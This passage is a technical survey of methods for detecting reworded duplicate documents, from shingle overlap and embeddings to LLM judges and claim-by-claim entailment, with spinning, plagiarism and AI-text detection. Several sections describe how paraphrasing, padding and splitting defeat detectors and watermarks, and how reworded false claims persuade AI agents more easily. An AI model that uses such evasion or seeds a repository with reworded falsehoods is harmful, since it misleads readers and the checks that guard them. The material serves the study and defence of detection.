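They first showed that the rewording kept the content. Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model, scored 54.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 85.9% after training on rephrased versions of the questions and answer options. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on rephrased questions raised its score from 28.7% to 95.3%. The model learned the answers from the rephrased questions even though they shared no run of words with the originals long enough for the overlap check to flag.

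Yang and colleagues then tested the detectors on three MMLU subjects. For each subject, they used 100 pairs made up of a question and its rephrased version, and 100 random pairs of questions. They reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pairs that are copies) and recall (the share of copies flagged). The word-overlap check looked for shared runs of 10 words, and the embedding checks used a similarity cutoff of 0.5. The two-stage check used embeddings to find the most similar items and then a language model to compare each pair.

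| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-word runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English encoder | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embeddings, multilingual encoder | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Two-stage check | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The zeros are partly built in, since the loop kept only questions that the word-overlap check had missed. The questions weren't selected to evade the embedding checks, which did well in five of six cases. In the sixth, the multilingual encoder found only about 6 of the 100 rephrased history questions (an F1 of 0.111), even though it found nearly all of their Chinese translations (0.985). Yang and colleagues don't explain this. The English encoder had the opposite weakness and found almost none of the Chinese translations except in algebra, where its F1 was still only 0.179.

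The right cutoff also varied by subject. Unrelated algebra questions resemble each other because they share stock phrases and symbols, so a cutoff of 0.4 would flag many of them as duplicates. A cutoff of 0.8 would suit algebra but miss many rephrased sociology questions. A company's repository could have the same problem if its network manuals are full of standard wording and its personnel policies are not.

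The two-stage check was the only one without a serious failure, though it was not the best in every subject. Part of its advantage is that the first stage has no cutoff and passes on the k most similar items however low their scores. A reworded copy can therefore still be caught if it remains among those k items. In the chain that Hu and colleagues describe, by contrast, the language model never receives a pair whose embeddings are too far apart. Without a cutoff, the two-stage check needs up to k model calls for every document, even those with no duplicate.

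The random pairs make the test easier than detecting near-duplicates in a real repository. Two sociology questions paired at random are easier to tell apart than two articles about neighbouring steps of one procedure. The test also gave every method the pairs to judge, so it provides little evidence of how often a copy would drop out of the top k in a large collection.

The same researchers ran the two-stage check on real training data. In CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model, it flagged rephrased versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. It flagged 31 in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of code. These counts depend on the language model's judgement, and they don't measure rewording alone, because some of the printed examples are almost word-for-word copies. Still, the CodeAlpaca result suggests that a language model can produce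 reworded duplicates without being asked to.

Developers still use word overlap for this job. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a contamination check that uses MinHash over runs of seven characters, with a Jaccard cutoff of 0.80 for benchmark questions and 0.95 within the training data. It acknowledges that paraphrases and translations can score low.

Later results for embeddings are mixed. Two embedding metrics recognised paraphrased copies almost perfectly in a benchmark of novelty metrics, which the next section covers. *SPARTA* (2025), a paper on generating paraphrases that make other models fail, reports weaker results. It used the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B and human-annotated examples to find the cosine cutoff that best separated true paraphrases from altered meanings. At the chosen cutoff of 0.825, precision was only 0.671, so about a third of the accepted texts were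 not paraphrases. The texts came from a search for inputs that would cause errors, so they were probably harder to classify than ordinary rewordings.

### Training an encoder to find duplicates

General-purpose encoders learn to recognise related meanings, which is different from finding duplicates, so Silcock and colleagues trained one for deduplication. They used scanned American newspapers, which printed many of the same agency stories, often shortened. The scans contain many misread letters. Student annotators grouped the copies by hand, producing a collection of 27,210 articles with 122,876 duplicate pairs.

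The duplicate pairs in the test set had an average five-word Jaccard similarity of only 0.23. The researchers scored each method with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the method's groups of duplicates agree with the annotators' groups. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| General-purpose encoder | 0.700 |
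| MinHash | 0.737 |
| Full comparison of three-word shingles | 0.750 |
| Trained encoder | 0.915 |
| Trained encoder plus a second model | 0.937 |

The general-purpose encoder did slightly worse than counting shingles, and training produced nearly all of the improvement. The second model in the last row is a cross-encoder, which processes both texts together instead of comparing their separate vectors. It is too slow to run on every pair, so it runs only on those that the first encoder scores above 0.92.

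The trained encoder also worked on text unlike its training data. It found 5,078 duplicates that hashing had missed in a set of patents from the web. Some patents in the set had been machine-translated, so their wording differed from other versions of the same patent. In a sample of 50 groups that only the encoder had found, 4% were false positives. On web news the share was 20%, often because one article was an updated version of the other.

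RETSim's encoder, by contrast, is trained to place altered versions of a text close to the original. Zhang and colleagues made these versions by introducing typos and look-alike characters, and by inserting, deleting or swapping words and sentences. This works well against spammers who disguise their messages. On 5,252 spam emails that had got past a filter, RETSim grouped messages from the same campaign better than a general-purpose encoder did, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.747 against 0.600.

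On the newspaper collection, RETSim scored 0.831 when comparing chunks, ahead of the 0.783 that Zhang and colleagues obtained by tuning MinHash. They call RETSim's result the state of the art, but their comparison leaves out the 0.915 from Silcock and colleagues' trained encoder. Unlike RETSim, that encoder had the advantage of training on the same collection. Neither result shows how the encoders would handle a fluent paraphrase, because the differences between the newspaper duplicates came from scanning errors and cuts. RETSim's training included random word substitutions but no rewriting that preserved meaning.

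Training also builds a particular definition of a duplicate into the encoder. Silcock and colleagues counted two articles as duplicates only if they came from the same original text, and labelled separate reports of one event as different. A help centre needs almost the opposite rule, because two support workers who independently explain the same password reset have created a duplicate. The help centre would need to train an encoder on labelled examples of such pairs, and on pairs of similar articles that readers need kept separate.

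## Comparing meaning: language-model judges and claim-by-claim checks

Word overlap and embedding methods compare numbers computed from documents. Two other checks compare the content directly but require more computation. A language model can compare two whole documents and classify them as duplicates or not. Alternatively, software can split a document into claims and test whether the rest of the repository already contains each one. Rewording affects these checks much less than it affects shingles, but both still depend on a less computationally intensive filter to choose what they examine.

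### Judging a pair

A pair judge receives two texts and a definition of a duplicate, and returns a short verdict. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) instructs the model to answer true if two records describe the same entity, event or message, even in different wording, and false if they only share a topic. *SemHash-LLM* (Fang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) allows three answers: duplicate, distinct or contained. "Contained" is useful in a repository because a page that repeats one section of a longer guide needs different treatment from a full copy.

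Models can answer this kind of question reliably. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* reports an audit of 2,400 duplicate decisions, all of which agreed with the majority of five human reviewers. The records were items such as messages and case entries, where it is usually clear whether two match, so the audit may have included few borderline pairs.

Models do worse at judging how new a text is. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), models gave high novelty ratings to research questions written by other models, while experts preferred questions drawn from real papers. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that a model's written reasons about a research idea's novelty often don't match its final verdict. It is better to ask a duplicate judge the narrower question of whether one text repeats another.

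### The filter in front of the judge

In a small store, the judge can compare a new item with every stored item. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) keep a list of behaviours to penalise during training. A model compares each proposed penalty with the whole list and discards it if an existing penalty already covers it. One of their runs produced only 20 penalties.

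A help centre is much larger. Two 400-word articles plus instructions come to about 1,200 tokens. At that length, judging all 50 million pairs among 10,000 articles would take some 60 billion tokens, and comparing one new article with the rest would take 12 million. *KARL* (2026), on training AI agents to answer questions from document collections, retrieves the 20 most similar items by embedding and judges only those, which at 1,200 tokens a pair would take 24,000 tokens per new article. Fang and colleagues go further and send the judge only the roughly 3% of candidates that their automatic scores leave uncertain.

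As in Hu and colleagues' chain, the judge never receives a copy that the filter misses. The share of duplicates that the whole system catches is therefore

share caught = (share the filter passes on) × (share of those the judge recognises).

The first share can easily be zero with a word-overlap filter. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) had three language models rewrite each of 200 news articles as a different newspaper would report it, keeping every fact, name and number. Their filter, which used MinHash over five-word shingles with a Jaccard cutoff of 0.6, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the 600 rewrites. The median Jaccard similarity of the rewrites was about 0.05, even though nobody had told the models to avoid detection.

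Embeddings are a better filter, though they also send the judge many articles that aren't copies. The median cosine similarity ranged across encoders from 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and from 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports of the same event. The best encoder still scored the rewrite above the independent report in 97% of comparisons. A false match in the filter only adds one call to the judge, so a designer can set the filter's cutoff much lower than would be fair for a penalty.

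Metales and colleagues also tried a filter that compares details instead of wording. It extracts the names, dates, numbers and quotations from the later article, and flags the article as a copy if fewer than 40% of them are missing from the earlier one. This caught 81 to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. When the rewriter also invented a few details, the share caught fell from 91% to 74%. The filter found only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own material. It also can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied". Help articles contain few names and quotations, so a version for a help centre would probably need to use button labels and error codes.

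A missed copy can also mislead AI agents that read the repository. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report, 76% after three identical reports and all of them after three reports in different words. Llama 3.2, a smaller model, accepted more claims after identical reports than after reworded ones. So for some models, a reworded duplicate is more persuasive than an exact one because it looks like a second source.

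### Entailment in one direction or two

Claim-level checks show which parts of two documents overlap, which a single verdict of "duplicate" or "distinct" does not. They test for entailment. One text entails another if a typical reader of the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. Entailment may hold in only one direction. For example, "the link expires after one hour" entails "the link expires", but the reverse is not true.

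Checking whether each text supports the other's claims distinguishes a duplicate from a summary or an extension. Suppose the repository already has a page that reads "Click Forgot password. The link in the email expires after one hour."

| New text | Stored page entails it | It entails the stored page | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the password recovery option, then use the emailed link before it runs out in 60 minutes. | Yes | Yes | Duplicate |
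| The emailed link expires after one hour. | Yes | No | Summary |
| Click Forgot password. The emailed link expires after one hour. Staff without a mailbox ring the help desk. | No | Yes | Extension |
| Passwords need at least 12 characters. | No | No | Different content |

A summary adds no facts, but it may still help readers in a hurry. An extension can replace the stored page without losing anything.

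Most real pairs overlap only in part, so the software first splits each document into claims. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements, defines the smallest unit as a statement that can be checked against a document and can't be divided into smaller facts that could be true or false separately. The overlap then has a separate value in each direction:

coverage of A by B = (number of A's claims that B entails) / (number of A's claims).

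### The password articles, claim by claim

If we leave out the help-desk line for now, each password article makes five claims:

1. Staff click "Forgot password" on the sign-in page.
2. The system emails them a link.
3. The link opens a page where they choose a new password.
4. They type the new password twice.
5. The link expires after 24 hours (older article) or one hour (newer article).

The articles share the first four, so coverage is 4/5, or 0.80, in both directions. Only the older article makes a sixth claim, the help-desk line. Including it lowers the older article's coverage to 4/6, or 0.67, and leaves the newer article's at 0.80. A correct merge has six claims: the four shared ones, the help-desk line and the one-hour limit.

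Rewording the older article doesn't change these figures if the model extracts and matches the claims correctly. But the wording of a claim can still affect the result. If "works for 24 hours" is read literally, the link also works for one hour, so a model might classify the old 24-hour limit as entailing the new one-hour limit. Wording the claim as "expires after 24 hours" avoids this.

The fifth claim also shows why a check needs more than two outcomes. Neither time limit entails the other, so a check that only tests for entailment treats the outdated limit as unique content worth keeping. *CLATTER* labels each claim as supported, contradicted or neither. With those labels, the system can send the conflicting time limits to someone who knows the right figure.

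The right next step depends on the repository. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) gives a model rules for removing repeated facts from patient records. "Patient has hypertension" and "history of high blood pressure" count as one fact, and an undated hospital admission is redundant if a dated one is on file. The rules keep admissions with different dates, as well as contradictory facts. Keeping both sides of a contradiction makes sense in a medical history, where a doctor may need to know that the sources disagree, but in the password article it would leave readers with two conflicting time limits.

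### Checking claims against the whole repository

A claim can also be redundant when no single document duplicates its source document. *PAGR* (2026), a mathematical framework for retrieval, defines a fact as redundant if it can be derived from the rest of the store. Both copies of a shared claim meet this definition, so the software has to delete one claim at a time and test again after each deletion to avoid removing both. The result depends on the order of deletion. Finding the smallest possible store is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

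Ai, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *NovAScore*, built a working version for news. It handles a new document in four steps:

1. A language model splits the document into claims, each a short statement that makes sense on its own.
2. For each claim, the software retrieves up to five stored claims with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6.
3. A language model reads the retrieved claims together and decides whether they entail the new one.
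4. The document's score is the share of its claims that are new. An optional weighting gives more influence to claims that appear in a summary of the document.

The token counts Ai and colleagues report add up to about 5,000 per article, roughly two thirds of them for extracting the claims and identifying the important ones. That is fewer tokens than judging 20 pairs of 400-word articles would take, because the entailment step processes a few retrieved sentences instead of whole documents. The claims can also go into the store for later comparisons.

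On 32 news articles, the entailment step agreed with human annotators 94% of the time about whether a claim was new, compared with 83% for cosine similarity alone. *RARE* (2026), which tracks repeated facts in collections of similar documents, also combines an embedding filter with a model check. Its rationale is that embeddings of short claims contain less unrelated content, which makes it easier to judge whether two claims are equivalent.

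But the check still filters claims by cosine similarity, so if rewording pushes a claim's cosine below 0.6, the entailment step never compares it with the original, and the claim counts as new. The check also can't flag a repeated fact that the model never extracted. Ai and colleagues' annotators found no incorrect claims among those the model had extracted, but the study didn't measure how many claims the model had left out.

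### A benchmark with planted copies

Liu and Zhai (2026) make the broadest comparison of these methods in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, which tests ten systems that assess whether a scientific paper is new. Each system scored a paper's novelty against a pool of earlier papers on the same subject, then scored it again after Liu and Zhai added some of the paper's content to the pool. The system passed if the score fell. An unchanged score counted as a failure, so a system that rarely changes its score can pass much less often than the 50% expected if scores moved up or down at random.

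The full test used the titles and abstracts of 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research. Liu and Zhai planted exact copies, as well as paraphrases by a language model that tried not to repeat any phrase longer than four words. They also extracted about seven claims from each paper, paraphrased them, and added them either to different papers in the pool, one claim per paper, or all to one paper.

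Eight of the systems produce a score or a yes/no verdict:

- Yin, named after its first author, measures the embedding distance to the nearest paper in the pool.
- RND (relative neighbourhood density) compares how crowded the embedding space is around the paper and around its neighbours.
- SemNovel measures distances to neighbours after flattening the embeddings into two dimensions.
- FastTextLOF looks for outliers among embeddings of titles.
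- NovAScore checks claims, as described above.
- The AI Scientist judge is a language model that searches the pool and reads what it finds.
- RAG-Novelty is a language model that rates a paper from 1 to 10.
- ARC compares keywords and titles.

The table gives the share of papers for which each system passed.

| System | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims, scattered | All claims in one other paper |
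|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RND | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| SemNovel | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| FastTextLOF | 0.52 | 0.50 | not tested | not tested |
| NovAScore | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| AI Scientist judge (three areas) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| RAG-Novelty | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| ARC | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Yin and RND caught whole-document paraphrases almost perfectly, but the test only required the score to move in the right direction. A duplicate check with a fixed cutoff might not do as well. The paraphrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to their originals, so a check using that encoder and a cutoff of 0.90, like Pan and Yu's, might have missed around half of them.

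Scattering defeats both metrics much more often because they compare whole documents. A planted claim changes Yin's score only if the paper containing it becomes the nearest in the pool, or was already the nearest and moves closer. The average distance fell from 0.230 to 0.211 when a quarter of the claims were planted, but only to 0.206 when all of them were. The first claims went into the most similar papers, which probably explains why the later ones made little difference.

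RAG-Novelty failed to register even a verbatim copy in 72% of cases, usually because its rating didn't change. The language model was given only the title and abstract of the paper under review and the average similarity and average date of the ten nearest papers, so it never received the copy itself. When Liu and Zhai replaced these averages with those from a random other paper, the ratings matched human reviewers' scores just as well. *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications* (2024), which introduced RAG-Novelty, had reported that it clearly outperformed other methods on pairs of papers. A method can evidently do well in such tests while making almost no use of the documents it should compare.

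The AI Scientist judge read the papers it retrieved and caught copies and paraphrases about equally often. But it missed 30% of exact copies and did no better than chance when a quarter of the claims were scattered. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might well do better.

### How the claim-based system did

In principle, NovAScore should have handled scattered claims best, because a claim-level check depends only on whether each claim is in the pool. When Liu and Zhai planted all of a paper's claims, NovAScore's average score was, as expected, almost the same whether the claims were spread across many papers (0.593) or placed in one (0.594).

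But the score was 0.642 before any planting, and it should have fallen close to zero once the pool contained every claim. Instead it fell by less than a tenth, and even with the claims planted word for word, it fell only to 0.576. The system therefore missed most of the planted content, either in the similarity search or at the entailment step. With a quarter of the claims planted, the score fell for 43% of papers, stayed the same for 32% and rose for 25%. The rises suggest a lot of noise in the model's verdicts.

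Liu and Zhai used GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, a much smaller model than the one Ai and colleagues used, and abstracts are denser than news reports. The result is therefore weak evidence against claim-by-claim checking in general. But it does show that an accuracy of 94% on one small set of news articles doesn't carry over to other texts and models.

Liu and Zhai tested the remaining two systems separately because neither gives a paper its own score. The first is a tournament in which a language model compares papers two at a time and picks the one more likely to have been accepted by a conference. A paper's rank fell about as often when they added an unrelated paper as when they added a copy, so the tournament doesn't detect duplication.

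The second is *OpenNovelty* (2026), which extracts a paper's contributions, searches for earlier work on each and cites passages as evidence. On 100 papers from two areas, it identified every exact copy, 96 to 100% of the paraphrases and 76 to 78% of the cases with scattered claims. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. These figures count correct identifications of planted papers, so they aren't directly comparable with the pass rates in the table. They are still the best evidence that a model can find scattered content, but the system used about 500,000 tokens per paper, roughly 100 times as many as NovAScore used on news.

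Natural overlap was harder to detect than planted copies. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the pool lowered Yin's score in 25% of cases and RND's in 34%. NovAScore's score fell in 47 cases and rose in 47, as expected by chance. The named work was typically the eighth-nearest paper in the pool. Many of these works overlap only partly with the disputed paper, so the test is stricter than looking for duplicates. Still, a system that sends only the nearest item to a judge, as Hu and colleagues' does, would miss most overlaps of this kind.

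### What rewording and splitting can still defeat

Rewording works best against the filter, but it can also exploit an unreliable judge, since a curator can try several versions and keep one that passes. Metales and colleagues generated ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, and their test of names and details missed 6% of the rewrites, all from just three articles. If each rewrite had independently had a 6% chance of passing, about 46% of the articles would have had at least one that passed. Some articles are therefore easy to disguise, while repeated attempts at others gain little. However, their rewriter received no feedback, and a curator able to see which versions pass could do better.

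A claim-level check that scores an article by its share of new claims can also be evaded by padding. Four of the five claims in the newer password article already exist elsewhere. If the curator adds five trivial but new claims, the redundant share falls from 80% to 40%, although the article still repeats the same four claims. Counting the repeated claims instead avoids this.

Splitting an article across several pages defeats a judge that compares pages in pairs, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a curator deletes the older password article and moves its six claims to six other pages. No page now duplicates the newer article, so the judge is right to call the pages distinct. But the repository still contains four of the claims twice, and the 24-hour limit is now on a page where nobody would think to look for it. Only checking each claim against the whole repository could find these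 claims.

That check would also flag some pages that readers need. A guide for new employees might take all its claims from other pages and still be useful because it puts them in one place. Its coverage would be 100%, the same as a pointless copy's.

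## Rewording against search engines, plagiarism checkers and AI-text detectors

Researchers produced most of the reworded texts described so far in order to test a method. Web spammers, plagiarists and people hiding their use of AI have reworded text to get past checks already in use. Search engines and plagiarism checkers compare a text with others to find a match, while an AI-text detector usually examines only the text itself. A repository's duplicate check is more like those of search engines and plagiarism checkers.

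### Spun articles

Search engines tend to rank a page higher when many other pages link to it. Spammers therefore posted articles linking to the site they wanted to promote, often putting the same article on hundreds of sites. Google responded with its Panda and Penguin updates, which lowered the ranking of pages with duplicate or manipulated content. The spammers then began "spinning" their articles, using software to replace words and phrases with rough synonyms so that the copies looked different. *DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) describes this as a direct response to duplicate detection. Spinning was cheap, with one seller offering to spin and post 500 articles for $5. The articles didn't have to read well, because their main purpose was to carry links.

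To measure the effect on word overlap, the researchers had a popular spinning program rewrite a 482-word article under 16 settings and compared the versions using four-word shingles. The average match ranged from 21.1% to 60.7%, depending on the setting, while five unrelated articles averaged 20.1%. The 20.1% is surprisingly high, since unrelated articles rarely share runs of four words. It may include each article's match with itself, which would add 20 points to an average near zero. If the other averages have the same flaw, the most heavily spun versions shared only about 1% of their shingles.

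Their own detection method compares the words that a spinning program can't replace because they aren't in its synonym dictionary. The researchers obtained the program's dictionary, which had 92,386 entries, and reduced each article to the words missing from it, about 6% of the text on average. Spun versions of the same article shared between 74.9% and 97.7% of these words, while unrelated articles shared 27.8%. In a test on 600 articles, this comparison matched every spun version to its source. For use on real websites, they added a second check that compared the remaining words and counted synonyms as matches.

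They then ran the method on 797 wikis that spammers were known to abuse. Of 632,966 English pages with substantial text from December 2012, 32.4% were exact duplicates and another 225,070 (35.6%) were spun. On GoArticles, a large article directory that tried to keep spam out, 7.0% of pages were spun.

Zhang, Wang and Voelker checked for errors by reading two pages from each of 198 groups the method had formed, and found no unrelated pairs. But 27 of 72 wiki pairs were mostly the same text with a different title or footer, so the count of spun pages includes many ordinary near-duplicates. The wikis had no labels, so the number of spun pages the method missed is unknown.

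A language model doesn't work from a fixed list of synonyms, so a curator couldn't use this method directly. But button labels and error codes could link a reworded help article to its original in much the same way, if the article contains enough of them and few other articles use the same ones.

Google's current rules depend less on wording. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google announced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reproduces Google's list of examples, which includes copying other sites' content and disguising it by "synonymizing, translating, or other obfuscation techniques". Google's guidance on generative AI content applies the same policy to people who use AI to generate many pages without adding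 value. Its *Spam policies for Google web search* also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in search results.

Google's policy doesn't forbid rewriting as such. In a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Softens Its Stance On Automated Translation Using AI*, Google said that it doesn't strictly treat AI translations as spam, and that the policy targets large amounts of unoriginal content with little or no value to users. Swapping in more synonyms doesn't help a spammer under this rule, because it doesn't make the page more useful. But Google still has to find such pages and judge whether they are useful, which is harder to automate than counting shared words.

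### Plagiarism from copying to paraphrase

Plagiarism checkers face a similar problem, and researchers have tested them in public for longer. PAN, a series of competitions for text-analysis software, ran its main plagiarism tasks from 2009 to 2015. The organisers copied passages from one document into another. They left some unchanged and disguised others by having a program shuffle and replace words, having people rewrite the passage by hand, or using software to translate it into another language and back. Later editions added summaries. Matching runs of words works well for verbatim copies but much less well for the other categories.

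Software that replaces words one at a time can leave detectable traces. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov reported strange expressions in journal articles, which they called "tortured phrases". For example, "artificial intelligence" had become "counterfeit consciousness", and "big data" had become "colossal information". The articles' writers had probably put existing text through paraphrasing software to get it past plagiarism checkers. An editor can find such a phrase with an ordinary text search, but it is only a sign that somebody has reworded the text, and the editor still has to find the source.

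Language models leave fewer clues of this kind because they usually recognise technical terms and keep them. Readers already had trouble identifying machine-paraphrased text in 2022. In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues tested 105 people, whose mean accuracy was 53%. The best automatic detector had an F1 of 66%.

PAN revived its plagiarism task in 2025. The organisers paired scientific articles on similar subjects and replaced paragraphs in one with AI-reworded paragraphs from the other (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*). The software received both articles and had to match each reworded paragraph to its source. The organisers also included genuine paragraphs that an AI model had reworded without using the other article. A system that merely recognised AI-written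 text would flag these too, and each would count as an error.

The table compares two baselines on these articles and on PAN's 2012 data. Recall and precision are measured by amount of text, not by number of document pairs.

| Method | 2012 recall | 2012 precision | 2025 recall | 2025 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of words | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Best embedding baseline | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

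Word matching missed 92% of the AI-reworded text. The best embedding baseline found most of it, but over 40% of what it flagged was not plagiarised. It also did worse on the older data, partly because it compared whole paragraphs and the older cases were often shorter. Nearly all the methods found less when the AI model was told to rewrite more thoroughly.

Two other embedding baselines flagged the genuine reworded paragraphs more often than the plagiarised ones, in one case about twice as often. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suggest this happened because the paired articles were already similar. Help-centre articles also resemble one another, so a penalty based on these two methods might mainly affect legitimate articles.

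The 2025 task made detection easier by giving the software the right pair of articles. In 2026 the software had to find the sources itself. One reason for the change, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), is that marking the exact boundaries of a copied paragraph means less when the paraphrase shares few words with its source.

For the new task, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, had four language models combine two to four scientific articles into a new one. The competing systems searched 100,000 articles for the sources of 200 such papers. These are the average shares of a paper's sources that each method ranked among its first 10 or 100 results:

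| Method | First 10 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 85.4% | 96.3% |
| BM25 | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Embeddings | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| Matching numbers | 17.0% | 22.0% |

BM25, the search formula that gives more weight to rare words, beat the embedding model that had been the best baseline in 2025. The organisers attribute this to the specialised terms in scientific articles, which often remain after heavy paraphrasing. Matching numbers alone found few of the sources, although the organisers had expected the language models to keep numbers unchanged. The winning team searched separately for each sentence of the suspicious paper, using both BM25 and embeddings, and combined the results. Single sentences worked better than longer passages, probably because each one usually draws on only one source.

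These figures are probably too favourable. The organisers began with 898 usable papers, discarded those that failed a length filter, and then had language models select papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. They also made a second set of 543 papers without this selection. On this set, BM25 found 55.0% of the sources in its first ten results, and the embeddings found 53.3%. The best system tested found 79.7%, but the winning team's system couldn't be tested because the team had not submitted its code. The second set also contained more papers on which every method did badly. Greiner-Petter and colleagues were unsure whether some of these papers retained enough of their sources to count as plagiarism.

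### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector has a different task, which is to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text without a source to compare it with. Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Others use statistical tests, such as DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model assigns lower probabilities to the altered versions, as is typical for AI-written text. A third approach is watermarking, in which the company that runs a model slightly shifts the model's word choices to create a pattern that software can recognise later.

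In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested AI-text detectors against a paraphrasing model they had built. They set each detector's cutoff so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. The table gives the share of texts by GPT-2 XL, an early language model, that each detector flagged before and after the strongest paraphrasing.

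| Detector | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% |

The paraphrases largely kept the meaning of the originals. By an automatic measure, 94.3% were closer in meaning to their originals than an average human paraphrase is. Paraphrasing defeats DetectGPT and the watermark because both rely on the first model's choice of words, and a second model replaces many of them. The researchers paraphrased each text only once and didn't use the detectors' scores to improve the result.

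Even without paraphrasing, DetectGPT detected almost none of the texts by GPT-3.5, a larger model, at the same cutoff. The fall from 70.3% to 4.6% therefore applies to an early detector and text from an old language model.

Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, tested 11 detectors, most of them newer than DetectGPT, mainly on short texts. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best detector was RADAR, whose developers trained it against a paraphrasing model. The table gives RADAR's results when it had to tell apart two texts, one of each kind.

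| Texts to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Human text and AI text | 0.910 |
| Human text and AI text reworded three times | 0.909 |
| Human text reworded by AI and AI text reworded by AI | 0.748 |
| Human text reworded by a person and by AI | 0.728 |
| AI text reworded once and three times | 0.526 |

Rewording AI text made almost no difference to RADAR, but it lowered the AUC of Fast-DetectGPT, a successor to DetectGPT, from 0.787 to 0.606. Zha and colleagues conclude that detectors can still recognise reworded AI text but have trouble telling whether a human or an AI wrote a text before an AI reworded it. This makes sense, because both kinds of text have the same AI style after rewording.

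The AUC also overstates how useful RADAR would be in practice. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it detected 14.2% of the AI texts and 14.0% of those reworded three times. A university that set it this way to avoid accusing innocent students would miss most AI-written work, reworded or not.

### Detecting origin and detecting a match

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence that compares a suspicious text with a language model's past output instead of analysing style. The company that runs the model stores everything it generates. When somebody submits a text, software finds the most similar stored entry and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a cutoff. This method detected 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased GPT-2 XL answers to long-form questions, compared with 55.8% for the watermark and 7.6% for DetectGPT.

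A paraphrase must convey the same information as the original, even if it removes every stylistic trace of the first author. A check that has the original can therefore compare content that rewording must at least partly preserve. The best version of the defence used BM25 to find the closest entry and then measured the overlap in single words, which survive rewording better than sequences of words do.

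A company's store contains only the output of its own models, so the search finds nothing if the text came from another company's model or from one that people run on their own computers. A repository doesn't have this gap because it contains both members of a duplicate pair by definition, so a duplicate check can compare them unless a filter prevents it.

Short paraphrases are much harder to detect. In a store of 2 million texts, BM25 detected fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when searching with only their first 20 words. The rate rose quickly as more words were used and began to level off at about 50 words. Most help articles are longer than this, but the documents in Pan and Yu's store are single sentences, so a match would be much harder to recognise there.

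### Large repositories

The search becomes less reliable as the store grows, because an unrelated text is more likely to resemble something in it. Krishna and colleagues detected 98.3% of the paraphrases with 1 million stored passages in the style of Project Gutenberg books, and 97.3% with 15 million. For passages in the style of Wikipedia, the rate fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. They raised the cutoff as needed to keep false alarms at 1%, so the larger store led to more missed paraphrases.

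A duplicate penalty normally has a fixed cutoff, and then the cost takes a different form. The original's score doesn't change when someone adds other documents, so the check catches as many reworded copies as before. But false alarms increase. If a share f of new articles wrongly match something in a repository, and the repository becomes m times as large with similar material, the share rises to about

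1 − (1 − f)^m.

If f is 1%, a repository that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 articles would have a false alarm rate of about 9.6%. The formula treats comparisons as independent, so it overstates the increase if a few articles cause most of the false matches. To avoid these deductions, an organisation would have to raise the cutoff, which would let more reworded copies through.

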